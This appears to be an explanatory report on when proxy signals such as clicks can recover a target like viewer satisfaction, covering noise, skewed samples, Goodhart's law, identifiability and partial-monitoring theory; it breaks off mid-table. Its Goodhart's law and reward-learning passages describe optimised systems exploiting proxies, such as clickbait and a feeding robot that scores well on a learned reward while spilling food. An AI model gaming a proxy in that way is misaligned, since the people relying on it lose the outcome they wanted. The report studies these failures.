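# When a proxy signal cannot recover the quantity a learner is meant to measure

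## Proxy signals, targets and learners

A proxy signal is an observed quantity that people use in place of one they cannot observe, or cannot observe in time. Climate scientists infer past climates from the width of tree rings. Economists use income per head as a rough guide to quality of life. Machine learning depends unusually heavily on proxies, because a learning system needs a number to learn from, and the things its designers care about rarely come as numbers. A search engine counts clicks because it cannot count satisfied searchers. A hospital that wants to predict recovery may have only discharge dates.

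A proxy signal usually works well enough in place of the target. When it fails, the remedy depends on the cause. If the signal is merely noisy, more data can fix the problem. More data of the same kind won't help if the signal never contained the needed information or the learner had no way to represent it.

### A film service

*When proxy-driven learning is no better than random* (Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin, 2022) describes a film service where a simulated recommender did no better than picking at random. Suppose a similar service files every film under a genre, shows each viewer a list of films and records which ones she clicks. Its owners want viewers to be satisfied with what they watch. One viewer, Ana, enjoys every film in Spanish and no others.

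Satisfaction is the *target quantity*, the thing the service ought to measure or improve. Clicks are the *proxy signal*. What connects them is a *signal model*, a rule that gives the probability of each signal for each state of the world. The simplest signal model for a film service is

$$P(\text{click on a film in genre } a) = \mu(a)$$

where μ(a) is the probability that the viewer likes a film from genre a. Under this rule a click means approval, give or take some chance. It helps to keep two signal models apart: the rule by which viewers really click, and the rule that the service assumes. Engineers may never write the assumed rule down, but anyone who reads a click as approval relies on one.

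The *representation* is the set of features, categories or internal codes in which a system describes its inputs. Here it consists of genres. A Spanish comedy and a Korean comedy have the same description, so the service has to treat them alike. The *learner* is the procedure that turns signals into estimates and estimates into choices. This one keeps an average click rate for each genre and mostly shows films from the genres with the highest averages. It can only output one score per genre. The set of possible outputs is its *hypothesis class*, which excludes rules such as "show Ana films in Spanish", whatever she clicks.

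### Why anyone uses a proxy

The target often takes a long time to observe. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) describe this problem at Spotify, the audio streaming company, which wants to recommend podcasts that people still play two months later. A show released last week has no 60-day record, and a recommender that waited for one would learn nothing about new shows while they were new. Their method uses the first days of listening to predict the 60-day figure and updates the prediction as more days come in. In a live test at Spotify, it clearly beat a version that ignored the early evidence. How much the early days can reveal depends on how listeners behave, and no choice of algorithm changes it. Zhang and colleagues measure it as the mutual information between the early record and the eventual outcome (roughly, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty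 about the other).

The same problem exists outside software. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that journals would ideally know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but nobody has that information then.

Other targets are rare, which makes them costly to collect in useful numbers. *Predicting with Proxies* (2018) examines hotel searches on the travel site Expedia, where bookings were about ten times rarer than clicks. A model of clicks therefore needs far less data to produce stable estimates, but it measures something slightly different from bookings, because a high price discouraged people from booking much more than from clicking.

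Some targets are private, such as a viewer's satisfaction, which a streaming service learns of only if she reports it. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) write in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* that some members finish a show and never press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which leaves the company unsure how much they enjoyed it.

### Noise

A second viewer, Ben, likes three in four comedies and half of all thrillers, and his clicks follow the simple signal model above. Chance plays a large part in what he clicks on any given evening. After ten films from each genre, the standard error of his click rate (the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one) is about 15 percentage points, and thrillers may well come out ahead. After a thousand films from each, it is about 1.5 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred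 times as much data reduces it to a tenth. Zobel and colleagues prove that under this signal model the average click rates converge on the viewer's true tastes, as long as the service keeps showing him every genre.

Noise is the benign failure, and it is also the one that gives people the habit of asking for more data.

### Skewed samples

Suppose the service also collects star ratings and uses them to estimate what people think of its catalogue. People choose what to watch, and then choose whether to rate it. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured how such choices affect ratings on LaunchCast, a Yahoo radio service. They asked users to rate ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, and compared these ratings with those the same users had chosen to enter. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among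 the random songs. About 65% of users said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it.

In some 1,700 cases in that study, a user had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well, so the individual ratings were sound and the skew came from which ratings existed. The direction of the skew can also vary. In Yahoo data that *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) analyses, self-chosen ratings cluster at both ends of the scale, with one star the most common, while ratings of randomly assigned songs become steadily less common from one star to five.

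More data from the same source does not repair a skewed sample. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, studied a survey of Facebook users that drew about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 it overstated the share of American adults with a first Covid-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, which the pollster had recruited from postal addresses, stayed close to the official count. The error in a survey average breaks down exactly:

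$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here N is the size of the population, n the size of the sample, σ the spread of answers in the population, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether that answer ends up in the sample. With a random sample, ρ is tiny, typically about one over the square root of N, and the error falls as n grows because the middle term shrinks. With a skewed sample, ρ can be many times larger, and collecting more responses in the same way does not reduce it. If the survey reaches one person in a thousand, the middle term is about 32, and for a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, σ is 0.5. A correlation of 0.01 then moves the estimate by 16 percentage points. By this calculation, the Facebook survey in April 2021 was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people, but its large n made the published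 margin of error minuscule.

The remedy is a better sample or, failing that, a good model of how people select themselves into the existing one. This failure is not fully separate from the one this report covers, because someone who doesn't know why people rate what they rate could fit many different sets of tastes to the same ratings. But a random sample of the same signal resolves that ambiguity, as it did for LaunchCast.

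### Goodhart's law

Some proxies track the target well until somebody acts on them. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the definition that best suits learning systems: a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

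"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" lists four mechanisms, all of which could affect a film service that uses clicks to measure satisfaction. In the *regressional* kind, picking the films with the most clicks also picks whatever else attracts clicks. If a film's click rate is its quality plus an unrelated bonus for a striking poster, and both follow bell curves of equal width, then on average only half of a top film's lead in clicks reflects quality. In the *extremal* kind, films with extreme click rates may differ from the ordinary films for which clicks and satisfaction rose together. A *causal* failure would occur if the service started films automatically and logged each start as a click, which would raise the click rate without changing satisfaction. Studios that learned to make misleading posters would produce the *adversarial* kind.

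Pan and colleagues, writing about Netflix, call click-through a strong baseline but warn that pushing it too far can promote clickbait at the expense of long-term satisfaction. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out the informal expectation that, in systems that learn by trial and reward, optimising a proxy at first improves the true objective, then makes it worse once the correlation between them breaks. How far this goes seems to depend on how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case where over-optimisation sets in when that gap is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large discrepancies are not especially rare.

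Goodhart's law assumes that a proxy was related to its target before optimization weakened the relationship. A service that optimizes the proxy less aggressively, or revises it and tests again, may recover some of that relationship.

### A distinction that was never there

Ana's case is different, and it can go wrong in two places. Suppose one film in five is in Spanish in every genre, and Ana looks at every film on her list. In one version of the service, posters show the language, and she clicks only on films she will enjoy. In the other, she can't tell the language until a film starts, so she clicks on everything and closes the films that aren't in Spanish. Both versions log her clicks but nothing she does afterwards.

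| | Click rate, Spanish films | Click rate, other films | Click rate in every genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posters show the language | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Posters hide the language | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When posters show the language, Ana clicks on a film exactly when she will like it, so her clicks are an accurate signal. But the service averages her clicks by genre, and every genre comes out at 20%. The service therefore cannot rank genres for her, and its picks are no better than random. This is a *representational gap*, a difference that affects the target but that the system's representation cannot express. Zobel and colleagues call the general condition representational incompleteness and distinguish it from familiar kinds of bias, such as bad labels or unbalanced data.

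The service does have a log of the films she clicked, and anyone who knows which films are in Spanish can see the pattern in it. The log alone helps little in choosing her next film, because people seldom watch the same film twice and a new film has no entry. A service that pooled data from many viewers might do better if it detected that certain films attract the same people. Its representation of films would then include something close to language, and that change would narrow the gap.

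When posters hide the language, the problem is in the clicks themselves. Even with a language label for every film, the service still finds 100% in both columns. Ana enjoys a fifth of the films she clicks on, but a viewer who enjoyed only Korean films, or one who enjoyed everything in the catalogue, would leave the same record. The target is then not *recoverable* from the signal, meaning that two possible states of the world produce the same signals but different targets.

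None of the earlier remedies would change the percentages in either row of the table. The percentages would stay the same even if Ana went through the entire catalogue, which would rule out a skewed sample, and did so a thousand times, which would average out any noise. They would also stay the same if the service did not act on the results, which would remove the pressure behind Goodhart's law.

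The two faults are independent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for systems that learn from human preferences: a coarse representation merges responses that people could tell apart, and the preferences can cause separate problems even when the representation keeps every distinction. On the film service, the repair depends on which faults are present. If posters show the language, a language label solves Ana's problem, whereas recording how long she watches only yields the same 20% in every genre. If posters hide the language, the label doesn't help until the service also records whether she is still watching ten minutes in. If posters hide the language and the service starts with only genre labels, an engineer who makes either repair alone will see no improvement in Ana's recommendations, and may reasonably but wrongly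 conclude that the repair was a bad idea.

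## When a signal determines its target

Whether clicks can reveal satisfaction depends on the signal model, so engineers can often answer the question by analyzing the model before they collect any data. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949 when he distinguished errors caused by a finite sample from limits that remain even with infinitely many observations. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) turns the idea into a definition that fits almost any target.

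Their definition starts from a set W of admissible worlds, which contains every state of affairs that the learner has not ruled out. On the film service, a world specifies which films each viewer would enjoy and how she clicks. Each world w has a target value τ(w) and produces a distribution of signals P_w, which an infinitely long log would reveal exactly. The target is recoverable if

$$P_w = P_{w'} \;\Longrightarrow\; \tau(w) = \tau(w') \qquad \text{for all } w, w' \in W$$

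One counterexample is enough to break the condition, and Ana provides one when posters hide the language.

Whether a target is recoverable depends a lot on W. If the service assumed that every viewer enjoys exactly a fifth of the films she clicks on, it could recover her satisfaction rate without observing a single click. But the result would rest entirely on the assumption, which might be false. When a target isn't recoverable, Basse and Bojinov use the term *identification region* for the set of values that remain possible given the signals and the assumptions. A narrow region may be enough for a practical decision.

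### Value, ordering and best option

A recommender often doesn't need the exact value of its target. Suppose the target is the share of viewers each genre satisfies. The *values* are recoverable if these shares are the same in every world that fits the signals. The *ordering* is recoverable if all those worlds rank the genres the same way, even if the shares differ. The *best option* is recoverable if the same genre ranks first in all of them. The values determine the ordering, and the ordering determines the best option, but neither converse holds. A viewer who ranks five genres reveals an ordering without revealing how much she likes any of them. If she only names her favourite, the other four could be in any order.

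A learner can sometimes identify the best action without an informative signal. In *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) give an example with two actions and feedback that never varies. One action always yields a reward of 1 and the other yields 0. The learner can't tell the outcomes apart, but it doesn't need to because the first action is always better. They then enlarge the set of admissible worlds so that rewards can be negative. The second action is now sometimes better, but the feedback still never varies, so every learner does badly in at least one world.

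### Two states

Suppose a film would either satisfy a viewer or not. Viewers it would satisfy click on it with probability 0.8, and other viewers with probability 0.3. If θ is the share of viewers it would satisfy, the click rate p is

$$p = h\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{h-f}$$

with h = 0.8 and f = 0.3. A click rate of 0.55 then means that the film would satisfy (0.55 − 0.3)/0.5, or 50%, of viewers.

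Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It is now also used with LLM judges, which are language models that grade the answers of other models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its raw pass rate overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. The formula removes this distortion, and it still works if the mix of right and wrong answers changes, as long as the judge's two acceptance rates stay the same.

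The formula fails when its denominator, h − f, which statisticians call Youden's J, is zero. If both kinds of viewer click with probability 0.6, the click rate is 0.6 whether the film would satisfy everyone or no one, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore assumes that J is not zero before proving anything about the estimator. The failure occurs in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on an LLM judge that monitored conversations with transaction agents and raised no flags in one batch, so reweighting its flags could not recover the true failure rate.

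θ is recoverable in principle whenever the click probabilities differ, even slightly, but the sample that the service needs grows with the inverse square of the gap. With h = 0.61 and f = 0.60, the gap is 50 times smaller than before, so the service needs about 2,500 times as much data. To estimate θ with a standard error of 2 percentage points, it needs about 2,500 viewers when the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, and about 6 million when they are 0.61 and 0.60. For most purposes, θ is then as good as unrecoverable unless the service has a very large log.

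### When nobody knows the click probabilities

So far we have assumed that the service knows h and f. If it doesn't, a click rate of 0.55 fits a film that would satisfy 50% of viewers, but it also fits one that would satisfy 25%, if h is 1.0 and f is 0.4. If the service knows only that satisfied viewers click at least as often as the rest, every share from 0 to 100% fits. If it knows that h is between 0.7 and 0.9 and f is between 0.2 and 0.4, the share must be between 30% and 70%. With another million clicks, the service could estimate the click rate more precisely, but the share could still be anywhere in that range.

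The usual remedy is a *gold sample*, a set of cases in which someone has measured the target itself. The service could ask some viewers whether they enjoyed the film and count how often each group had clicked. Lee and colleagues estimate a judge's rates this way from answers that people have graded. Errors in the estimated rates are divided by J in the final answer, just as errors in the click rate are, so a weak signal also needs a large gold sample. If the true click probabilities were 0.61 and 0.60, the service would have to question roughly 19,000 viewers of each kind for the estimated gap to be two standard errors from zero.

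The ordering of genres can survive even when h and f are unknown. As long as h is larger than f and both are the same for every genre, the click rate rises with θ, and the genre with more clicks has more satisfied viewers. Work on noisy labels relies on a similar fact. Researchers there often measure a scoring rule by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a share π of the clicked cases and a smaller share π′ of the unclicked cases are truly positive, and that clicks depend on nothing else about the case. Then a little algebra gives

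$$\text{AUC}_{\text{clicks}} - \tfrac12 = (\pi - \pi')\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac12\right)$$

The scoring rule that best separates clicked from unclicked cases therefore also best separates satisfied from dissatisfied viewers. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) traces this result to 2015, and *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that finding this rule doesn't require knowing π or π′, whereas minimising the ordinary error rate does. The AUC measured against clicks is still misleading, because if satisfied viewers click with probability 0.8, dissatisfied viewers click with probability 0.3, and half of viewers are satisfied, a rule with a true AUC of 0.90 has an AUC of only about 0.70 against clicks.

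The requirement that the probabilities be the same for every option may not hold, and click rates can then rank options in the wrong order. Suppose people are less likely to click on documentaries, so that h = 0.6 and f = 0.2 for them, while h = 0.8 and f = 0.3 still hold for thrillers. Documentaries that satisfy 60% of viewers then get a click rate of 0.44, while thrillers that satisfy only 50% get a higher rate of 0.55.

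*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case like this with real models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but an LLM judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points lower. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was about 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38). Applying the standard correction with one pair of rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval that excluded zero. With separate rates for each model, the interval no longer excluded zero, but it ran from about −64 to +53 points. A method that gives more weight to the human grades when the judge is poor got the direction right but overestimated the gap at about 15 points.

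Correcting with the wrong signal model can thus do more harm than not correcting at all, and a confidence interval won't reveal the problem because it is calculated on the assumption that the model is right. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and comparing the results before pooling anything. That seems right, although it loses much of the saving in human labour that made pooling attractive.

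### More than two states

With more states and more kinds of signal, a table of probabilities takes the place of h and f. Researchers in weakly supervised learning, who train classifiers on cheap or unreliable labels, call it a *transition matrix*. Its entry T_yz is the probability of signal y when the true state is z. If the vector q holds the share of cases in each true state, and s the share of each signal, then

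$$s = Tq$$

Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama (2021), in *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification*, assume that T has a *left inverse*, a matrix R with RT = I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the signal shares by R then returns the true shares, since Rs = RTq = q. For the film with click probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, the matrices are

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & -0.6 \\ -0.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

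and applying R to signal shares of 0.55 and 0.45 gives 0.5 and 0.5, as before.

A left inverse exists only if there are at least as many kinds of signal as there are states, but this condition is not sufficient. Suppose annotators sort films into three genres, make a mistake with probability e, and choose between the two wrong genres at random when they are wrong. At e = 2/3, each label appears a third of the time whatever the film's true genre, so the matrix has no inverse. Recovery becomes possible again when e exceeds 2/3. If annotators are always wrong, the share of films truly in a genre is 1 minus twice the share of labels naming it, so anyone who knows they are always wrong can recover the true shares exactly.

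Yoshida and his co-authors also consider labels that list several candidates, such as "comedy or thriller". The true genre is always on the list, and each wrong genre is added with some fixed probability. The true shares can be recovered unless that probability is 1, in which case every label lists all three genres. Three genres give seven possible labels, so T has more rows than columns and many left inverses. A second proxy can also add rows.

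All of this requires the learner to know T. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) shows that if T and the true class probabilities are both unknown, many pairs of them produce exactly the same noisy label frequencies. One such pair is the identity matrix and the noisy label frequencies themselves, which amounts to assuming that every label is correct. A service that treats clicks as approval makes this assumption, and it can predict future clicks perfectly even if it is wrong about approval.

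One way to recover the target is to use an *anchor point*, a case that certainly belongs to a known class. A film sure to satisfy everybody, for example, would have a click rate of exactly h. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama's method requires every class to have anchors, but doesn't require knowing which cases they are. Noise pulls the probabilities of different cases closer together, so among the solutions that fit, the method selects the one in which the cases differ most. Their experiments support the method, but the existence of anchors is another assumption that noisy labels alone can't confirm.

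The argument also assumes that T is the same for every case. If annotators confuse comedies and thrillers more often in foreign films, the learner needs a separate matrix for foreign films.

A learner that only has to pick the most likely class can sometimes ignore T. If mistakes are random and spread evenly over the wrong classes, the most likely class stays the same as long as e is below the critical value (2/3 for three classes). Uneven mistakes can change it. If a film is a comedy with probability 0.6 and a thriller with probability 0.4, and annotators mislabel 30% of comedies but no thrillers, the most likely label is "thriller", at 58%. *Label Noise* (2024) measures how far a learner can trust noisy labels as they stand, and its measure falls to zero when the noisy and true labels have different most likely classes. In the film example, someone who knows the 30% figure can still recover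 the true probability of comedy by dividing the 42% of "comedy" labels by 0.7, which gives 0.6.

### Averages without the full distribution

A film service rarely needs to know how many viewers are in each state. It may only want an average, which it can sometimes recover even when it can't recover the full distribution.

Suppose viewers are bored, content or delighted, with click probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. There are three states but only two signals, click or no click, so T has no left inverse. A click rate of 0.5 could mean that everyone is content, or that half are bored and half delighted. If the service values the three states at 0, 0.5 and 1, both mixes have an average value of 0.5, as does every other mix with that click rate. The service can compute the average by scoring each click 4/3 and each non-click −1/3. A bored viewer then scores 0 on average, a content one 0.5 and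 a delighted one 1.

If the service cares only about delight and values the states at 0, 0 and 1, no such scores exist. The average is 0 if everyone is content and 0.5 if half are delighted. The general rule is that an average is recoverable for every mix of states when some set of scores w, one for each kind of signal, satisfies

$$v = w^{\top} T$$

where v lists the values of the states. In the language of linear algebra, v must lie in the row space of T.

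Scores are also necessary, because when none exist, the mix of states can change in a way that moves the average but leaves every signal's share the same. Here, if one of two content viewers becomes bored and the other becomes delighted, the expected number of clicks stays at 1.0, while the number of delighted viewers rises by one.

A signal can still determine its target at the extremes. If the click rate is 0.8, everyone must be delighted, so the share of delighted viewers is recoverable. Basse and Bojinov account for such cases by distinguishing targets that are recoverable at a particular signal distribution from those that are recoverable at every distribution. In practice, a service with very happy or very unhappy viewers may learn more from its clicks than one whose viewers fall in between.

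### Learners that never see their losses

A recommender also chooses what to show, which affects what it observes. *Partial monitoring*, a branch of learning theory that began with work by Aldo Rustichini in 1999, deals with learners that choose actions but never see how well they did.

In the standard game, an adversary secretly picks one outcome for each of n rounds. In each round the learner picks an action. The *loss matrix* L gives the loss L_ai of action a under outcome i, and the *feedback matrix* Φ gives the symbol Φ_ai that the learner sees. The learner knows both matrices but sees neither the outcome nor the loss. Its *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. Researchers usually study the minimax regret, which is the regret of the best possible learner against the worst possible sequence of outcomes.

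To find the best action, a learner needs only the differences between the actions' losses, not the losses themselves. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives a small game that shows how much easier the differences can be to recover.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of action A | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Loss of action B | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
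| Feedback from either action | x | y | x | y |

After an x, the learner can't tell whether A would have cost 1 or 1/2, but B was better by 1/2 in both cases. After a y, A was better by 1/2. (People's choices between options leave a similar gap, since they depend on differences in reward and not on its absolute level.)

The general conditions concern pairs of neighbouring actions. For any long-run mix of outcomes, some action has the lowest average loss. Two actions are *neighbours* if the sets of mixes for which they are best share a full border. A pair a and b is *globally observable* if there are scores v(c, symbol), one for each action c and each symbol it can produce, such that

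$$\sum_{c} v(c, \Phi_{ci}) = L_{ai} - L_{bi} \qquad \text{for every outcome } i$$

These scores work like the 4/3 and −1/3 for clicks, except that the learner may have to gather its symbols from several actions. If it picks action c with probability P_c, it can divide the score for the symbol it sees by P_c, and the results average to the true difference in loss. A pair is *locally observable* if the scores need only the feedback from a, b and any action that ties with them along their whole shared border. A game has either property if all its neighbouring pairs have it.

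Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that every finite game falls into one of four classes. Earlier work had not classified the games in which some action can tie for best but is never the only best action.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret over n rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No neighbouring actions, because one action is always best | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | About √n, up to logarithmic factors |
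| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | About n^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | Neither | Proportional to n |

Ignoring constant factors, regret over a million rounds is about 1,000 in an easy game, 10,000 in a hard one and 1,000,000 in a hopeless one.

In hard games, regret grows as n^(2/3) over n rounds because the learner has to play clearly inferior actions to get information. Suppose it spends m rounds on such an action, which adds regret proportional to m. Its estimate of the loss difference then has an error of about 1/√m, which could add regret of about n/√m over the remaining rounds. The total regret is smallest when m is about n^(2/3), and that minimum is also about n^(2/3). An easy game avoids this trade-off because, while the choice between two candidate actions is close, the actions that distinguish them are never much worse than the candidates themselves.

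In a hopeless game, two mixes of outcomes produce the same feedback for every action but have different best actions. The best action is then unrecoverable under the original definition, and trying more actions doesn't help.

### The spam filter

Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the four classes with a simplified spam filter. It can file an email as spam, deliver it, or answer "don't know", which incurs a loss c but reveals whether the email was spam. In practice, the third action might mean asking the user.

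| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | What the filter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| File as spam | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| "Don't know" | c | c | Whether it was spam |

If c = 0, the filter can answer "don't know" every time and never lose anything. The game is trivial.

Suppose c is 0.4. If less than 40% of the mail is spam, the filter should deliver everything. If more than 60% is spam, it should file everything as spam. Between those levels, "don't know" has the lowest expected loss. Filing and delivering are therefore not neighbours, so the filter has to compare each of them only with "don't know", and that action supplies all the feedback it needs. If an email is spam, the loss from filing it is 0.4 lower than the loss from "don't know", and if it isn't spam, the loss is 0.6 higher. Those two differences can serve as the scores. The game is therefore locally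 observable, and regret grows like √n. The same rate holds at c = 0.5, where "don't know" is never better than both guesses but ties with them when exactly half the mail is spam.

If the loss c for answering "don't know" is 0.6, that answer is never the best one, because one of the two guesses always has an expected loss of 0.5 or less. Filing and delivering are now neighbours, and neither reveals anything. Only "don't know" is informative, and its loss is at least 0.1 higher than the expected loss of the better guess. The game is therefore globally but not locally observable, and regret grows like n^(2/3).

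The change at one half is less abrupt than it sounds. When half the mail is spam and c = 0.51, each question adds only 0.01 more loss than a guess, and the two rates would probably look similar over the first few thousand emails.

Without a "don't know" option, no algorithm can prevent a spam filter's worst-case regret from growing in proportion to the number of emails, n. Suppose every email is spam in one world and none is in another, and the filter receives the same signal in both. It must then behave the same way in both. Whether it files an email as spam or delivers it, it makes a mistake in exactly one of the two worlds, so its expected mistakes across them add up to n. In at least one world it therefore makes n/2 or more, while the best fixed action makes none. Adding an option to ask, even one with a large penalty, reduces the regret to n^(2/3).

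Low regret doesn't mean the filter is good. With c = 0.4 and half the mail spam, a filter that always answers "don't know" has no regret but annoys its users.

### What the theorem leaves out

The four rates are for the worst case. A filter that has no "don't know" option and files everything as spam does very well if most mail is spam. *Adaptive Stochastic Partial Monitoring* therefore separates the minimax regret from the regret against one fixed opponent, which can be much smaller. The rates also omit constants that depend on the game and can be very large. Lattimore and Szepesvári list as an open problem whether a learner can get the √n rate in a hard game when the outcomes happen to stay within an easy part of it.

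The learner also knows both matrices. I take this to be the theorem's most demanding assumption for anyone who works with proxies.

For a film service, knowing the feedback matrix means knowing exactly how satisfaction produces clicks, which is usually uncertain. If the matrix is wrong, the scores are wrong too, and a learner can settle confidently on the wrong action even in a game that the theorem classifies as easy.

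The division into classes also depends on having finitely many possible outcomes. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (2022) shows that with infinitely many, for any exponent between 1/2 and 1 there is a game whose regret grows roughly as n raised to that exponent. Additional structure can restore the classes. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) uses similar observability conditions for games in which losses and feedback are linear functions of a hidden vector, and the rates are again √n, n^(2/3) and n, up to logarithmic factors.

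Regret may also be too harsh a standard when the feedback could never have revealed the outcomes, because it compares the learner with someone who knows them. Rustichini's original version compares the learner with the best loss that anyone could guarantee given the feedback. By that standard, a spam filter that can't ask the user for labels and tosses a coin has no regret, since no strategy can guarantee an error rate below one half. This is fairer to the learner, but the filter still misclassifies about half the user's messages.

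### Adding context

A real spam filter reads an email before classifying it. Researchers had already extended the theory to learners that see a context, such as the words of an email, before each choice. The probability of each outcome depends on the context through an unknown function. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives computationally efficient algorithms that let this function come from a very general class.

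In each round, the method fits a regression model to past contexts, actions and symbols, uses the model to estimate the expected loss of each action, and chooses an action partly at random. In globally observable games, it usually takes the action with the lowest estimated loss and occasionally tries any of the others. In locally observable games, the higher an action's estimated loss, the less often the method picks it. The regret grows like n^(2/3) in globally observable games and √n in locally observable ones, multiplied by a factor that reflects how hard the regression problem is. Other methods had reached these rates, but they required either a far more restricted class of functions or solving, in every round, an optimisation problem with no known efficient algorithm.

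Balagopalan and colleagues tested the method on a router that chooses between serving a cheap model's answer and paying for a stronger model's. Serving the cheap answer gives no feedback on whether it was right, while paying for the stronger model's answer costs 1 and reveals whether the two agree. The game is easy because the informative action is one of the two candidates. On 12,648 yes-or-no questions, with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the cheap model and Llama-2-13B-Chat as the strong one, the method had a lower average cost than an established competitor at every penalty they tried for a wrong answer. A much simpler method, which explores for a while and then commits, was competitive despite its worse theoretical rate.

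The researchers tuned every method by its total cost, which a router deployed in this game would never observe. They also counted the strong model, Llama-2-13B-Chat, as always correct. This might be undesirable in deployment because the "loss" is then itself a proxy that measures disagreement with that model.

The theory still assumes that the learner knows both matrices and that they are the same in every context. It also assumes that the class of functions contains the true relationship between context and outcome, and it excludes games with actions that can only tie for best. Even under these conditions, the guarantee compares the learner only with the best policy that uses the same context. If the film service knows only a film's genre, every policy has zero regret for Ana, because every genre has the same 20% chance of pleasing her.

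## Features the learner lacks

A service that could distinguish films by language could please Ana every time. Whether adding a language label would fix the problem depends on where the service loses the language. Information about a film passes through a log, a set of input features, a class of possible rules and often an internal code before it affects a recommendation, and a distinction between films can be lost at any of these stages.

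### Where a distinction can disappear

Suppose a film service logs the genre and time of each click but not the title. Nobody can later work out which of a user's clicks were on Spanish-language films, even with a catalogue that correctly lists every film's language. The service has to change what it records and wait for new data.

Records of human behaviour can lack information in less obvious ways. Suppose a person showing a robot how to clear a table carries full cups over a laptop. She may not care about the laptop, or she may not have been thinking about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature an attention parameter β, which measures how reliably the person's behaviour reflects that feature. When β is near zero, the demonstrations are about equally likely whatever weight she places on the feature. More demonstrations of the same kind won't show whether she cares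 about the laptop, though asking her might.

The log can also hold a distinction that the learner's *input features* leave out. This happens in Ana's case when posters show the language, because the service has the titles but gives the learner only genres. Adding a language column fixes this, even for old clicks. In a robotics example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot arm to make it work farther away from her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, so it adjusts the features it does have and learns something she didn't intend.

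Tien, He and colleagues measured how much a missing input can affect a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They fitted a reward model to comparisons between pairs of feeding attempts, then trained the robot to score well on that model. When the reward model had all the relevant features, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the model had no information about the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. The missing information was needed only to learn the goal, since a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same partial view.

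Some learners have the right inputs but can't combine them because their *hypothesis class* is too limited. A service might know both genre and language but only be able to add a separate score for each. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a simulated driver that could only learn rewards linear in its features made no progress on a task where the teacher's reward was non-linear. An adaptive teacher kept choosing that task anyway. A learner with a non-linear reward function did not have this problem.

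Finally, a system may lose the distinction when it compresses its inputs into an *internal code*. Which repairs can work depends on the stage where the distinction is lost.

| Where the distinction disappears | Example | More data of the same kind | A larger model | New features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The log has genres but no titles | No | No | Only for data logged from now on |
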